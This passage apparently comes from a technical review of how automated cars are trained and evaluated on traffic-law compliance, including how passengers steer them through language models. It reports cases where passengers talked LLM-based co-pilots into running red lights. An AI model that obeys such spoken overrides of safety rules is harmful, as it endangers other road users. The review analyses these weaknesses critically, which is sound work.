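Action D copies the expert exactly, but training makes it less likely because it does not yield to the pedestrian. If none of the four actions slowed down, their rule scores would be identical and so would cancel out, and training on the group would only move the policy towards the expert. The policy can therefore learn to yield only if random variation sometimes produces a slower action.

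Dagda and colleagues tried three versions of this method. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) divides each difference by the spread of rewards in the group. GDPO standardises the rule score and the imitation penalty separately before combining them. Dr. GRPO uses the plain difference, as in the table, and also drops a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The experiment therefore cannot show which of these two changes was responsible for Dr. GRPO's results.

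### What the overall compliance rate hid

On about 3,600 held-out images, the imitation-trained model passed 92.9% of the rule checks. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised this to 97.6%. The other two versions reached 97.3% and 97.4%, so the differences among the three are within the variation between training runs.

The scores for individual rules, which run from −1 for constant violation to +1 for full compliance, are more revealing.

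| Rule | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yielding | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The imitation-trained model failed every check of the yielding rule but still passed 92.9% of checks overall, because the rule seldom applied. Yielding checks made up at most about 7% of the total, since the model failed only about 7% of all checks. A compliance rate above 90% therefore does not show that a model slows for pedestrians.

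There was a similar gap in compliance with the speed rule that the average did not show. The imitation-trained model complied in every case in clear weather and on wet roads, but in only 43.6% of cases on icy roads. All three versions of reinforcement learning raised compliance on icy roads to 100%.

Dagda and colleagues attribute the icy-road failures to the demonstrations, which did not always comply with the rules. That is plausible, since the expert program that produced them managed its speed by reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead. But the imitation-trained model also copied the expert poorly. Its throttle differed from the expert's by an average of 47% of the full range, and this fell to 19% after reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO. If the expert's violations had been the main problem, imitating it more closely should have reduced compliance, but compliance rose. Some of the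 improvement may therefore come from better imitation.

The paper describes driving data from clear and rainy weather only, so the vision-language model may have misclassified some wet roads as icy. The motion model also leaves out tyre slip, which matters most on ice.

Reinforcement learning hardly improved compliance with following-distance rules, adding about two to four percentage points to the imitation-trained model's 75% to 87%, depending on the conditions. The right distance changes constantly with the speed of the car ahead, the traffic lights and the road surface, whereas yielding only requires the car to start slowing down at the right moment.

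The Dr. GRPO policy had the best compliance but also braked the most. When driving straight, it braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two versions, and accelerated in only 4%, compared with about 10%. This follows from the reward, because a slower car can satisfy all three rules and the reward includes nothing for reaching the destination. Only the imitation penalty discourages needless braking. The results do not separate necessary from needless braking, so it is unclear how much of the extra compliance came simply from driving more cautiously.

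To see what each rule contributed, Dagda and colleagues retrained the Dr. GRPO policy, removing one rule at a time from the reward. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. The results for following distance support this, since violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without the distance rule. But yielding violations rose from zero whichever rule was removed, reaching 6.1% without the yielding rule, 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. With so few yielding cases, perfect compliance may depend on the exact training set-up.

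The evaluation was also entirely offline. The policy predicted the next five actions for recorded images but never had to continue driving from the situations those actions would have created. The evaluation covered only three rules, a small part of the Highway Code. Most importantly, the same evaluator supplied the reward and the test results. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, no yielding rule applies in training or in the test. A score of 1.00 therefore means that the policy matches the evaluator's judgments. CARLA records the true positions of pedestrians, so natural next steps would be to test the policy against those records and to let it drive.

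### Learning to predict violations

Huang and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich use the margin by which a path satisfies a rule (its temporal-logic robustness) as the reward. This gives the learner more information than a score of +1 or −1, because it distinguishes a near miss from a serious violation.

In many reinforcement learning systems, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The Munich system replaces the actor with a conventional planner. The planner generates candidate paths for the next two seconds, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and uses the critic's estimates to choose among the rest. Because the critic estimates rewards beyond those two seconds, it can steer the planner away from a position that is lawful now but leads to a violation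 later.

Like Braoui and colleagues, they had to guard against an unwanted incentive. When the car earned rewards only for compliance, situations near the destination had a lower value than those far from it, because less time remained to earn rewards. They added a reward for progress, with a weight of 8 against 10 for the rule, so the rule is a penalty rather than a hard constraint.

They used 100 recorded traffic scenes, with no-overtaking signs added by hand, to train a separate critic for each of three German motorway rules. With a sign at 300 metres, a planner without a critic began to prefer the right lane at 250 metres. With the critic, the preference began at about 230 metres, and earlier for a car in the left lane. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the 20-metre difference gives 0.8 seconds more warning. However, the critic received the distance to the sign from 100 metres away,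 whereas the other planner detected signs only from 50 metres, so the longer range may explain part of the earlier response.

The critic for safe following distance learned to predict about 90% of the variation in its rewards. The critic for a rule against driving faster than the traffic to the left remained unstable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the many interactions between vehicles. Their evidence is mainly training curves and maps of the road positions the critic scores highly. These results support the idea of anticipation, but they do not show how much it helps, because Huang and colleagues do not report how many violations the system prevented.

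### When obeying red lights lowers the score

A policy trained for compliance may look worse on a standard benchmark. *DriveZero* (Xiaomi EV, 2026) describes a driving system that learns without copying human drivers. A policy called DriveRL first learns by reinforcement learning in simulated scenes based on real traffic, and a camera-based model then learns from DriveRL. DriveRL's reward covers collisions, leaving the road, reaching a goal and six aspects of driving quality, including speeding, but it has no term for red lights.

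In a separate experiment, Xiaomi added one. The share of red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six scores on nuPlan, a benchmark that lets a policy drive through recorded scenes, also fell. The six scores come from three sets of scenes, each run once with traffic that replays its recorded motion and once with traffic that reacts to the car.

| nuPlan scenes | Score without red-light reward | Score with it | Change | Estimated change if a violation meant a score of zero |
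|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, replayed traffic | 94.29 | 93.08 | −1.21 | +0.6 |
| Validation, reactive traffic | 93.19 | 91.35 | −1.84 | −0.1 |
| Hard, replayed traffic | 84.85 | 81.71 | −3.14 | −1.5 |
| Hard, reactive traffic | 85.65 | 82.96 | −2.69 | −1.1 |
| Random, replayed traffic | 93.79 | 92.36 | −1.43 | +0.3 |
| Random, reactive traffic | 93.09 | 91.79 | −1.30 | +0.4 |

The explanation in *DriveZero* is that nuPlan does not count red-light violations. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They had to leave traffic-light compliance out of a comparison with nuPlan because nuPlan does not support that measure when the policy drives.

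This explains why better compliance earned no points, but not why the scores fell. Something the benchmark does measure must have become worse, most likely progress, because a car that waits at a red light covers less ground. Xiaomi gives no breakdown of the scores to confirm this. The last column of the table roughly estimates the scores if each violation reduced the score for that scene to zero, assuming that violations are equally common in all six tests and occur in otherwise average scenes. On those assumptions, the red-light reward would improve three scores, leave one almost unchanged and still lower the two for hard scenes. The benchmark's omission therefore accounts for much of the apparent loss, but perhaps not all of it.

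Developers who choose between models by their nuPlan scores would reject the one that follows traffic law more closely. The version of DriveRL that produced Xiaomi's main results had no red-light reward. DriveRL's camera-based successor scored 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8, but that score does not include red-light compliance either.

The problem extends beyond traffic lights. Among the untrained planners that Smirnova and colleagues tested, the one with the highest conventional driving score, 39.6, had the lowest rate of both obeying signs and reaching its destination, 2.9%. Avoiding collisions was correlated with obeying signs in most categories, but there was almost no correlation for signs that restrict the route, since a car can drive the wrong way down an empty street without hitting anything.

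### Excusing violations that the human driver also committed

The second version of NAVSIM, which Cao and colleagues introduced, does count red lights. It multiplies four penalty terms, for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light, by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities. Suppose a path would earn 0.94 for those qualities. If the car runs a red light, the penalty term is zero and so is the score:

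0 × 0.94 = 0

The benchmark makes an exception if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation in the same scene. It then ignores the penalty, and the path keeps its 0.94. Cao and colleagues give two reasons for this. The label may be wrong, for example if the data assign a traffic light to the wrong lane, or the driver may have had a good reason for the violation, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round a stationary obstacle.

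According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), when the human driver committed the same violation, the benchmark keeps the scene and drops only the penalty for that violation. This exception applies only to the original recorded scenes. In a second stage, the benchmark places the car in artificially generated variations of each scene and penalizes violations even if the recorded driver committed them too.

The first version of *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) dealt with doubtful recordings more bluntly, by removing scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. It also removed scenes that were too easy. The average human score rose from 91% to 95%, so the human result that later systems are reported to beat comes from scenes in which the human drove well by the benchmark's own measure.

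Both practices make sense for finding errors that are the model's own. They are less suitable for measuring obedience to the law, because the exception removes the violations that a policy copies from its demonstrations. If the recorded drivers run three red lights in 100 scenes, and a policy runs the same three and one more, the policy has committed four violations but the benchmark counts one. A policy that reproduced every human violation and added none would have a perfect record.

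Xiaomi's figures of 3.88% and 2.03% likewise include only violations in scenes where the human complied, so the total number of red-light violations may be higher. Publishing the rate with and without this exception would show how much the exception changes it. Someone could then inspect the excused cases to separate wrong labels and sensible manoeuvres from ordinary lawbreaking.

Speeding is probably the violation that human drivers commit most often. nuPlan scores compliance with the speed limit, but neither version of NAVSIM does.

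Human behaviour can even replace the law as the standard. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a violation rate of 0.0% for constraints that its system inferred from recorded drives. The system estimates how typical each small movement is of human driving and counts those that are too unusual as violations. Its planner enforces the same threshold that the test uses. A rate of zero therefore means that the car drove the way the recorded people did, including any habitual violations of traffic law. Geng and colleagues also added fixed limits by hand, including a top speed of 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), but none of them covers traffic lights or priority.

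## When an automated car may break a traffic rule

A runtime check needs a fallback for when every path breaks some rule, and a training reward needs a weight for each violation. In both cases, someone has to decide when the car may break the law. Most of the hard cases are ordinary. For example, a delivery truck is double-parked on a two-way street, with a solid line between the car's lane and the oncoming one. The car can wait until the truck leaves, wait for a clear view and then cross the line, or cross at once towards oncoming traffic. Hardly anyone defends the last option, but there are at least four views on how to choose between the first two.

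### Only to avoid a collision

The strictest view comes from Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, who argues in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that an automated car should break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. He reasons that automated systems should be accountable to humans, and that traffic law is how people already hold drivers accountable.

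Gerdes and collaborators at Ford worked this out in detail. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a duty of care to every road user, which the car may not breach for one person in order to help another. The car may set aside a provision of the traffic code only if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision;
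- no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision;
- the system predicts that obeying the code would do greater harm;
- the manoeuvre breaches no duty of care to anyone else.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car, too close for it to stop, on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. Before crossing, the planner must also predict that the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the planned path, typically about 10 seconds ahead.

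The legal basis for breaking a traffic rule is the necessity defence, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. D'Amato and colleagues cite a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The conditions for the car are narrower than this defence, because a car that breaks rules only to avoid collisions would not exceed the speed limit to get a bleeding passenger to hospital.

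The double-parked truck threatens no collision, so the exception does not apply. But some traffic codes let drivers enter the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. Under those codes, D'Amato and colleagues would let the car treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and cross when reasonably safe. Where the code does not allow this, the car waits, and a developer who thinks the rule pointless should take it up with the regulator. D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance may reduce mobility somewhat.

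Courts do not reliably excuse small violations. A Texas court held that leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch is not an offence if it is prudent, but a Florida court let police stop a driver for halting more than 12 inches from the kerb.

### As a competent human would

Many human drivers would go round the truck without hesitating, and would drive at 75 mph in a 65 mph zone if everyone else did. Gerdes reports that some people in the industry favour "naturalistic driving", in which an automated car speeds when humans do. Gerdes objects that this has no legal basis. Tesla's request to let its cars exceed the speed limit in Europe to match surrounding traffic is based on a similar idea.

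The safety argument for driving with the flow of traffic is that a much slower car forces others to brake and change lanes. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed an AV safety consultant who said that automated cars should match prevailing speeds when keeping to the posted limit would increase risk. This is an opinion, not a measurement, and driving faster has a drawback, because a car at 75 mph carries a third more kinetic energy than the same car at 65. The consultant did not accept every local habit and wanted automated cars to obey the rules at roundabouts even where drivers routinely ignore them.

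Anyone who wants a car to drive like a competent human must define "competent". *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo and three universities, points to two mathematical models of a careful driver in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. Other researchers compared these models with recorded human drivers and found that one generally reacted later than the humans and the other earlier.

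Fraade-Blanar and colleagues propose a standard of good driving called "drivership". It distinguishes what people expect drivers to do, based on experience, from what they think drivers ought to do. Another category covers behaviour that could improve the road system but that nobody yet demands. For example, people expect drivers to speed but think they ought to drive at a safe speed "anchored by the posted limit". Drivership follows what people think drivers ought to do, as far as that is feasible, so it gives little support to speeding to keep up with traffic.

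They consider human behaviour a weak benchmark for following traffic rules because people break them so often, but they also think that hard-coding every rule and demanding a perfect record may overlook emergencies and instructions from police officers. They suggest testing a car's ability to comply, then monitoring it on the road against "acceptably low" rates of specified events. They give no figure for an acceptable rate, and the benchmarks they describe are internal to the company. They also admit that society has no settled view on some questions. Under drivership, the car could pass the truck if most people think a driver ought to, but someone would first have to find out what most people think.

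### Ranking the rules

A third approach is to decide in advance which rule yields when rules conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and increases with the severity of the violation.

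When the order is complete, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Let r₁ be the most important rule, r₂ the next, and so on:

path x is better than path y if rₖ(x) < rₖ(y) at the first k where rₖ(x) ≠ rₖ(y).

There is always a least bad path, so the car is never left without an answer, as it can be under hard constraints. Here are the options for the truck, with illustrative numbers:

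| Option | Endangers others (1 = yes) | Seconds across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the truck leaves | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Wait for a clear view, then cross | 0 | 6 | 1 minute |
| Cross towards oncoming traffic | 1 | 6 | None |

Suppose the rules are ranked "do not endanger others", then "do not cross the line", then "make progress". Waiting behind the truck and crossing the line with a clear view are tied on danger, so the car waits because waiting doesn't break the second rule. It would wait however long the truck stayed, because progress matters only when options tie on both higher rules. If "make progress" ranked above "do not cross the line", the car would cross when it had a clear view. It would drive into oncoming traffic only if progress also ranked above the safety of others.

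If crossing a line carries a penalty, a long enough delay would outweigh a short crossing. A strict ranking allows no such trade-off, which can produce odd results whether progress or staying within the line ranks higher. If progress ranks higher, the car would cross the line to save a single second, whether it was behind a slow bus or a parked truck.

In their examples, Censi and colleagues split progress into two parts. A rule against getting stuck behind an obstacle ranks above lane keeping, and a preference for shorter paths ranks at the bottom. The car may therefore cross the line to pass a parked truck, but not to save a few metres. Someone still has to define when a lane counts as blocked, which is harder when the truck will leave in thirty seconds than when it will stay much longer.

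In one planning test, the car could squeeze past a stationary vehicle without leaving its lane. The planner did so when lane keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher. Someone getting out of the stationary vehicle would presumably prefer the extra room.

### Who sets the order

Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* uses the double-parked truck as an example and says a car should resolve such conflicts "Just as a safe human driver would". But if the maker bases its ranking of rules on human practice, the ranking only formalises the previous view, and a safe human driver is still difficult to define.

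In another test by Censi and colleagues, the order of the rules changed which vehicle the car hit. Their planner was driving at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions ranked equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling on the wrong side of the road at a higher speed than it would have hit the other one.

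The second order spares the driver who was in the correct lane, as the duty of care described by D'Amato and colleagues also requires. It also reduces the manufacturer's liability, so the manufacturer has an interest in the outcome. Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not choose these priorities, and that national or global regulations should set those concerning safety and liability after public debate.

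Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse a preference already in the rulebook: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the order and let each manufacturer add rules for comfort and driving style below it. But the regulator's part could be large. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

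### Law as a price

Economic analysis of law starts from what people want and treats legal rules as part of the circumstances in which they pursue it. In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) apply this idea to a simulated car. They argue that a new law supplies a context that determines which preferences guide the agent, rather than directly changing what people like. In their example, a company that wants profit and faces an emissions threshold expands production up to the threshold. Beyond it, the company treats the penalty like a price and compares it with the extra profit.

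Constant and colleagues simulate a car that has to decide whether to move from the left lane to the right. The car has a constant aversion to being honked at and a mild preference for reaching the right lane, which becomes much stronger when a siren signals an emergency vehicle. When the line between the lanes is solid, the car stays in its lane unless there is a siren, in which case it crosses the line despite the honking. Constant and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it would be safe on a road.

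The car has no preference for obeying the law itself. Without a siren, it stays behind the full line because it expects other drivers to honk if it crosses. If it learned to expect no honking, for instance on an empty street, it would have no reason to obey. Constant and colleagues suggest that such a model could learn its preferences from local behaviour, citing pedestrians who ignore red lights in France but respect them in Germany. A car that learned this way would stop obeying rules that local people no longer follow.

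Suppose crossing the line in front of the truck carries a $200 fine, and police catch one offender in a hundred. The expected fine is $2, so a passenger who would pay $5 to avoid the wait gains by crossing. The fine would have to exceed $500 to deter this passenger. Pricing does have one advantage over a ranking, because it can distinguish a slightly late passenger from a desperate one. But it measures urgency by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need.

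In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that AI systems can learn from the worked-out solutions in statutes and court decisions, and objects that earlier writers treated law mainly as a way to police badly behaved AI. Law controls conduct through authority and duties such as obedience and loyalty, as well as through penalties. In Boeglin's example, an AI assistant booking a hotel room may not blackmail the hotelier into a lower rate, even if the customer would not mind.

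A passenger's willingness to pay the fine therefore does not make it permissible for the car to cross the line. The two accounts differ most where nobody enforces the rule, because the duty to obey it remains even when there is no fine to pay. Boeglin lists flaws and gaps in the law among the likely objections to this approach, and the case of the truck may reveal such a gap if the legislators who banned crossing the line never considered a blocked lane.

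### What 18 experts thought about passing a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology looked for the reasons that should guide a decision about whether an automated car may break a traffic rule. They invited 35 specialists in automated driving to be interviewed. Eighteen agreed, 12 from universities and six from industry. The participants worked in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel.

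The interviews began with open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. From the answers, the researchers derived 13 categories of reasons:

- regulatory compliance, social legitimacy, fairness and equality, and adaptation to local norms;
- risk minimisation, environmental responsibility, and efficiency;
- comfort, acceptance by users and the public, and interaction with other people on the road;
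- continuous vehicle control, handing control back to a driver, and the readiness of driver and system.

The experts then watched a video in which a passenger has to reach an important meeting on time. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with a solid double yellow line. The oncoming lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

The only expert who said the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one who specialised in the legal aspects of automated driving. Several others said it should overtake, arguing that a car following closely makes a cyclist uncomfortable, frustrates the passenger and disrupts traffic. Across the interviews, the experts put safety first and considered efficiency and comfort only alongside it. They treated legal compliance as conditional and were often willing to set it aside. Suryana and colleagues propose that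 the car should obey the law by default, but may depart from it for comfort, efficiency or the environment if safety is fully maintained.

This goes much further than the collision exception, and the interviews are weak evidence for it. Interviewers asked what the car would do, so the experts mostly volunteered their views on what it should do, and those views cannot be treated as a poll. The experts also had different situations in mind. One believed that UK law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, in which case overtaking breaks no rule. Five expected a human to take over and overtake, which a passenger without controls cannot do. The paper describes one expert both as advocating strict rule-following and as thinking the car should overtake.

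### Turning the reasons into a score

In a related paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, put numbers on a similar scene. A policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who cares about time and a cyclist who cares about safety and comfort each rate a path from 0 to 1:

score = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

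The weights add up to 1. The factor B is largest when they are equal and falls to zero if anyone's weight is zero, so that nobody is ignored altogether. For a given set of weights, though, B is the same for every path, so it cannot change which path is chosen unless it reduces all scores to zero.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap to the cyclist scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is hard to reconcile with the experts' insistence on safety. The formulas help explain it, because the driver's and cyclist's ratings fall the longer the car follows closely, while crossing the line lowers the policymaker's rating only slightly. That rating is still 0.82 at a moment when the car is one metre over the line. Each rating is also averaged over the whole path, so a brief violation or close pass has less effect.

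Small changes in the weights could change which path ranks first. Suryana and colleagues say that the method neither endorses breaking traffic rules nor prescribes the right weights. Someone has to choose the weights, as with the rulebook's order, and a weight of 0.4 is harder to debate in public than a ranking such as "safety before lane markings".

### Predictability, safety and the growth of exceptions

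The four views lead to different answers in ordinary traffic. Under the ranking in this table, a car may cross the line to get past a blocked lane, but it may not cross the line or exceed the speed limit to save time.

| View | Double-parked truck | Slow cyclist, solid line, empty oncoming lane | Traffic at 75 mph in a 65 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to avoid a collision | Waits, unless the code lets drivers pass an obstruction | Stays behind, unless the code allows passing | 65 |
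| As human drivers do | Crosses when clear | Probably overtakes | About 75 |
| Ranked rules | Crosses when clear | Stays behind | 65 |
| Law as a price | Crosses if the time saved is worth more than the expected sanction | The same calculation | The same calculation |

A car that weighs rule violations against the passenger's time is the hardest for other road users to predict, because they cannot see how much of a hurry the passenger is in. A car that drives like the vehicles around it is easy to anticipate in routine traffic, but nobody can look up what it will do in an unusual case. People can read a traffic code or a published ranking of rules in advance, although neither specifies what a planner will count as an obstruction.

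Only the exception for avoiding a collision has built-in protection for third parties, through the duty of care. A ranking of rules protects them if it puts their safety first. Weighing a violation by its sanction protects them only as far as the sanction reflects the danger, and driving with the flow of traffic protects them only as well as human drivers already do.

D'Amato and colleagues make a strong argument about legitimacy. If a state lowers a speed limit from 65 to 55 mph, cars that obey the law slow down as soon as the change takes effect, whereas cars that follow the flow of traffic slow down only when human drivers do. If automated cars followed the flow, the state would lose a direct way to make its roads safer. A ranking of priorities preserves the state's control if a public authority sets the order. The best-supported arrangement is therefore probably a ranking in which legislators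 or regulators write any exception for blocked lanes, safety ranks above that exception, and the passenger's hurry ranks below the traffic rules.

Exceptions can still grow under any of these views. The collision exception can widen through vague words, since D'Amato and colleagues allow a car to interpret them in favour of mobility when the risk is reasonable. A double-parked truck is an obstruction, and a developer may soon be tempted to call a slow cyclist one too. One small edit can change a ranking, and outsiders will notice only if the order is public. If automated cars that follow the flow of traffic become common, they will increasingly follow one another, and nothing will pull their speed back towards the limit. If the law is treated as a price, a company with a large fleet can budget for fines, as delivery firms do for parking tickets, and break the same rule every day.

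## Adapting the driving to the passenger within the law

Traffic law already permits most of what passengers want from a car. On a clear road with a 65 mph limit, a car may lawfully drive at 58 or 65, stay two or four seconds behind the car ahead, and overtake a truck or stay behind it. Some researchers want passengers to make these choices, as long as every option offered is lawful and safe. Manufacturers already offer a coarse version of this choice through driving modes such as "sport" and "comfort", or Tesla's speed profiles for drivers who supervise the system. Newer systems respond to ordinary speech or learn a person's preferences from how they drive.

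The main design decision is where to limit the passenger's influence. Engineers can restrict the passenger to a fixed list of commands, train the policy to respond to the passenger, or remove unacceptable actions before the policy chooses one. The choice matters most when the software misunderstands the passenger or the passenger asks for too much.

### A fixed list of commands

*Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction* (Seegert, Moller and Betz, 2026) describes a spoken co-pilot for Autoware, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, planning and control. A language model receives the passenger's speech, the car's current status and a description of the permitted commands, and returns a short structured command, such as one to set the maximum speed to 90 km/h. Another program passes the command to Autoware only if it is on the permitted list and any number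 in it lies within preset bounds, so the car does not carry out commands that the language model invents.

The list covers destinations, questions about the trip, lasting settings such as following distance, single manoeuvres such as overtaking, and corrections to what the car perceives. The model translated 97% of 200 test instructions correctly, but only 73% without the worked examples. Translation took 1.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 24 metres, so the system suits preferences better than emergencies.

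Seegert and colleagues also ran one simulated trip 30 times, and it failed only once, because of a server error. During the trip, the passenger told the car to override a red light, and it did. The command is meant for lights that the car has misread, but the check covers only whether an action is permitted and within its bounds. A fixed list restricts the car to what its engineers allowed, so it keeps the car within the law only if they allowed nothing unlawful.

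*Autoware.Flex* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2024) had earlier added conditions to each command. Its language model translates a request into a change to one Autoware setting, and a rule base specifies when the car may make that change. For example, a rule could forbid lane changes above 70 km/h. The system checks the conditions for up to ten seconds and drops the request if they are not met. After a change, a timer restores the original setting. Requests that match no rule have no effect. The model translated 87% of 200 test sentences correctly with a purpose-built knowledge base, compared with 32% with the Autoware manual.

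In a parking lot, the group's prototype stopped about three metres from a pedestrian instead of one when the user asked for more distance. It also used the opposite lane to pass a traffic cone when asked. In simulation, it drove through a junction after the user said that the red light was broken. The rule for that request requires the car to be stationary and to have detected a traffic light. Any car waiting at a working red light meets both conditions, so the rule would also allow the request from a passenger who was just tired of waiting.

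Some requests need a sequence of manoeuvres. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use five conventional planners, one each for keeping the lane, changing left, changing right, accelerating and braking. A language model might turn "I feel unsafe" into a left lane change, acceleration and lane keeping. The model writes a script once, with triggers such as "move right when the gap exceeds 20 metres", and the planners drive the car.

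The group tested this on 1,050 instructions in nuPlan scenes. The car carried out 84% of the instructions, compared with 51% and 28% for two other systems that follow instructions. It avoided collisions in 99% of scenes and had a perfect speed-limit score, but the test did not score whether it obeyed red lights or priority rules.

Liu, Gong and colleagues argue that even after a risky instruction or a mistake by the language model, the car takes only actions from planners with built-in safety constraints. Their own results weaken this argument, because the car avoided collisions in only 57% of scenes when it used the acceleration planner alone. Safety therefore also depends on switching planners at the right moment.

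A simpler option is to let words change only the planner's priorities. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, sort requests into aggressive, normal and conservative styles for Baidu's Apollo. Apollo plans its speed by minimising a cost:

cost = w₁ × position error + w₂ × speed error + w₃ × acceleration + w₄ × jerk

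Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Each style has its own weights and its own range of permitted acceleration. The passenger can make the car change lanes more briskly, but lane boundaries and obstacles remain constraints on steering in every style, whatever the weights. The safety margin around the car is adjustable.

### A policy trained to respond to the passenger

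Purdue University's earlier road trials of Talk2Drive used GPT-4 to turn passengers' commands into high-level driving decisions. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that the system reduced how often a human took over, but only in simple junction and parking scenarios with little other traffic. The system also did not account for a person's long-term habits.

*Drive My Way* adapts the driving policy to both a person's habits and their words. Thirty people drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals, and each filled out a profile with questions about their background and driving. One network converts each profile into a list of numbers, and another does the same for short stretches of that person's driving. Training brings the two lists closer together for the same person and pushes them apart for different people, so a new user only has to supply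 a profile.

A vision-language-action model proposes an ordinary action, and an extra output adjusts its speed and steering to suit the profile and the passenger's words. To teach the model to respond to words, Wang and colleagues use the same group-comparison method as Dagda and colleagues, with this reward:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if nobody changed speed or direction. The efficiency term is highest at a preferred speed. A language model suggests the weights, the threshold and the preferred speed for each instruction and scenario, and experts review its suggestions.

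An aggressive instruction raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency, and lowers the safety threshold. The passenger can therefore change the safety limit as well as the priorities within it. The reward has no term for traffic law.

| Instruction style | Successful runs | Driving score | Average speed | Distance to car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 71.6% | 82.7 | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m |
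| Neutral | 71.0% | 82.0 | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m |
| Aggressive | 67.4% | 79.5 | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m |

Aggressive instructions led to about four more failed runs in every hundred, although Wang and colleagues describe the loss as small. The effect also varies with whose profile the car is using, which a test with an average passenger could miss. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score from 98.6 to 96.7 with one cautious driver's profile, but from 95.1 to 84.0 with one fast driver's.

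The profiles themselves worked well. Ten evaluators compared the model's driving with the original drivers', and their similarity ratings averaged about 8 out of 10, including for two drivers whose data the model had not trained on.

In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to infer what passengers want even when they do not ask. They used questionnaires and interviews with 226 adults to build a dataset that covers emotions, posture and personal attributes as well as words. Their model first estimates the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, preferences and risk tolerance, and then selects an aggressive, standard or conservative style. It selected the right style in 85% of 240 test cases. When it selects the wrong one, a passenger who never made a request may not know what to correct.

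### How much the wording matters

*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) measures how instructions change a planned path. The instructions came from doScenes, a dataset in which annotators watched recorded drives in Boston and Singapore and wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to produce each manoeuvre. The researchers gave these instructions to OpenEMMA, an open-source driving model, and compared its paths with the real driver's in 849 scenes.

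Without instructions, the model occasionally planned paths that ran far outside the scene, often when the car should have stayed still. Instructions prevented most of these failures and cut the average error by 98.7%. After the researchers removed about 20 extreme scenes, the benefit was much smaller:

| Instruction | Average error | Change from no instruction |
|---|---|---|
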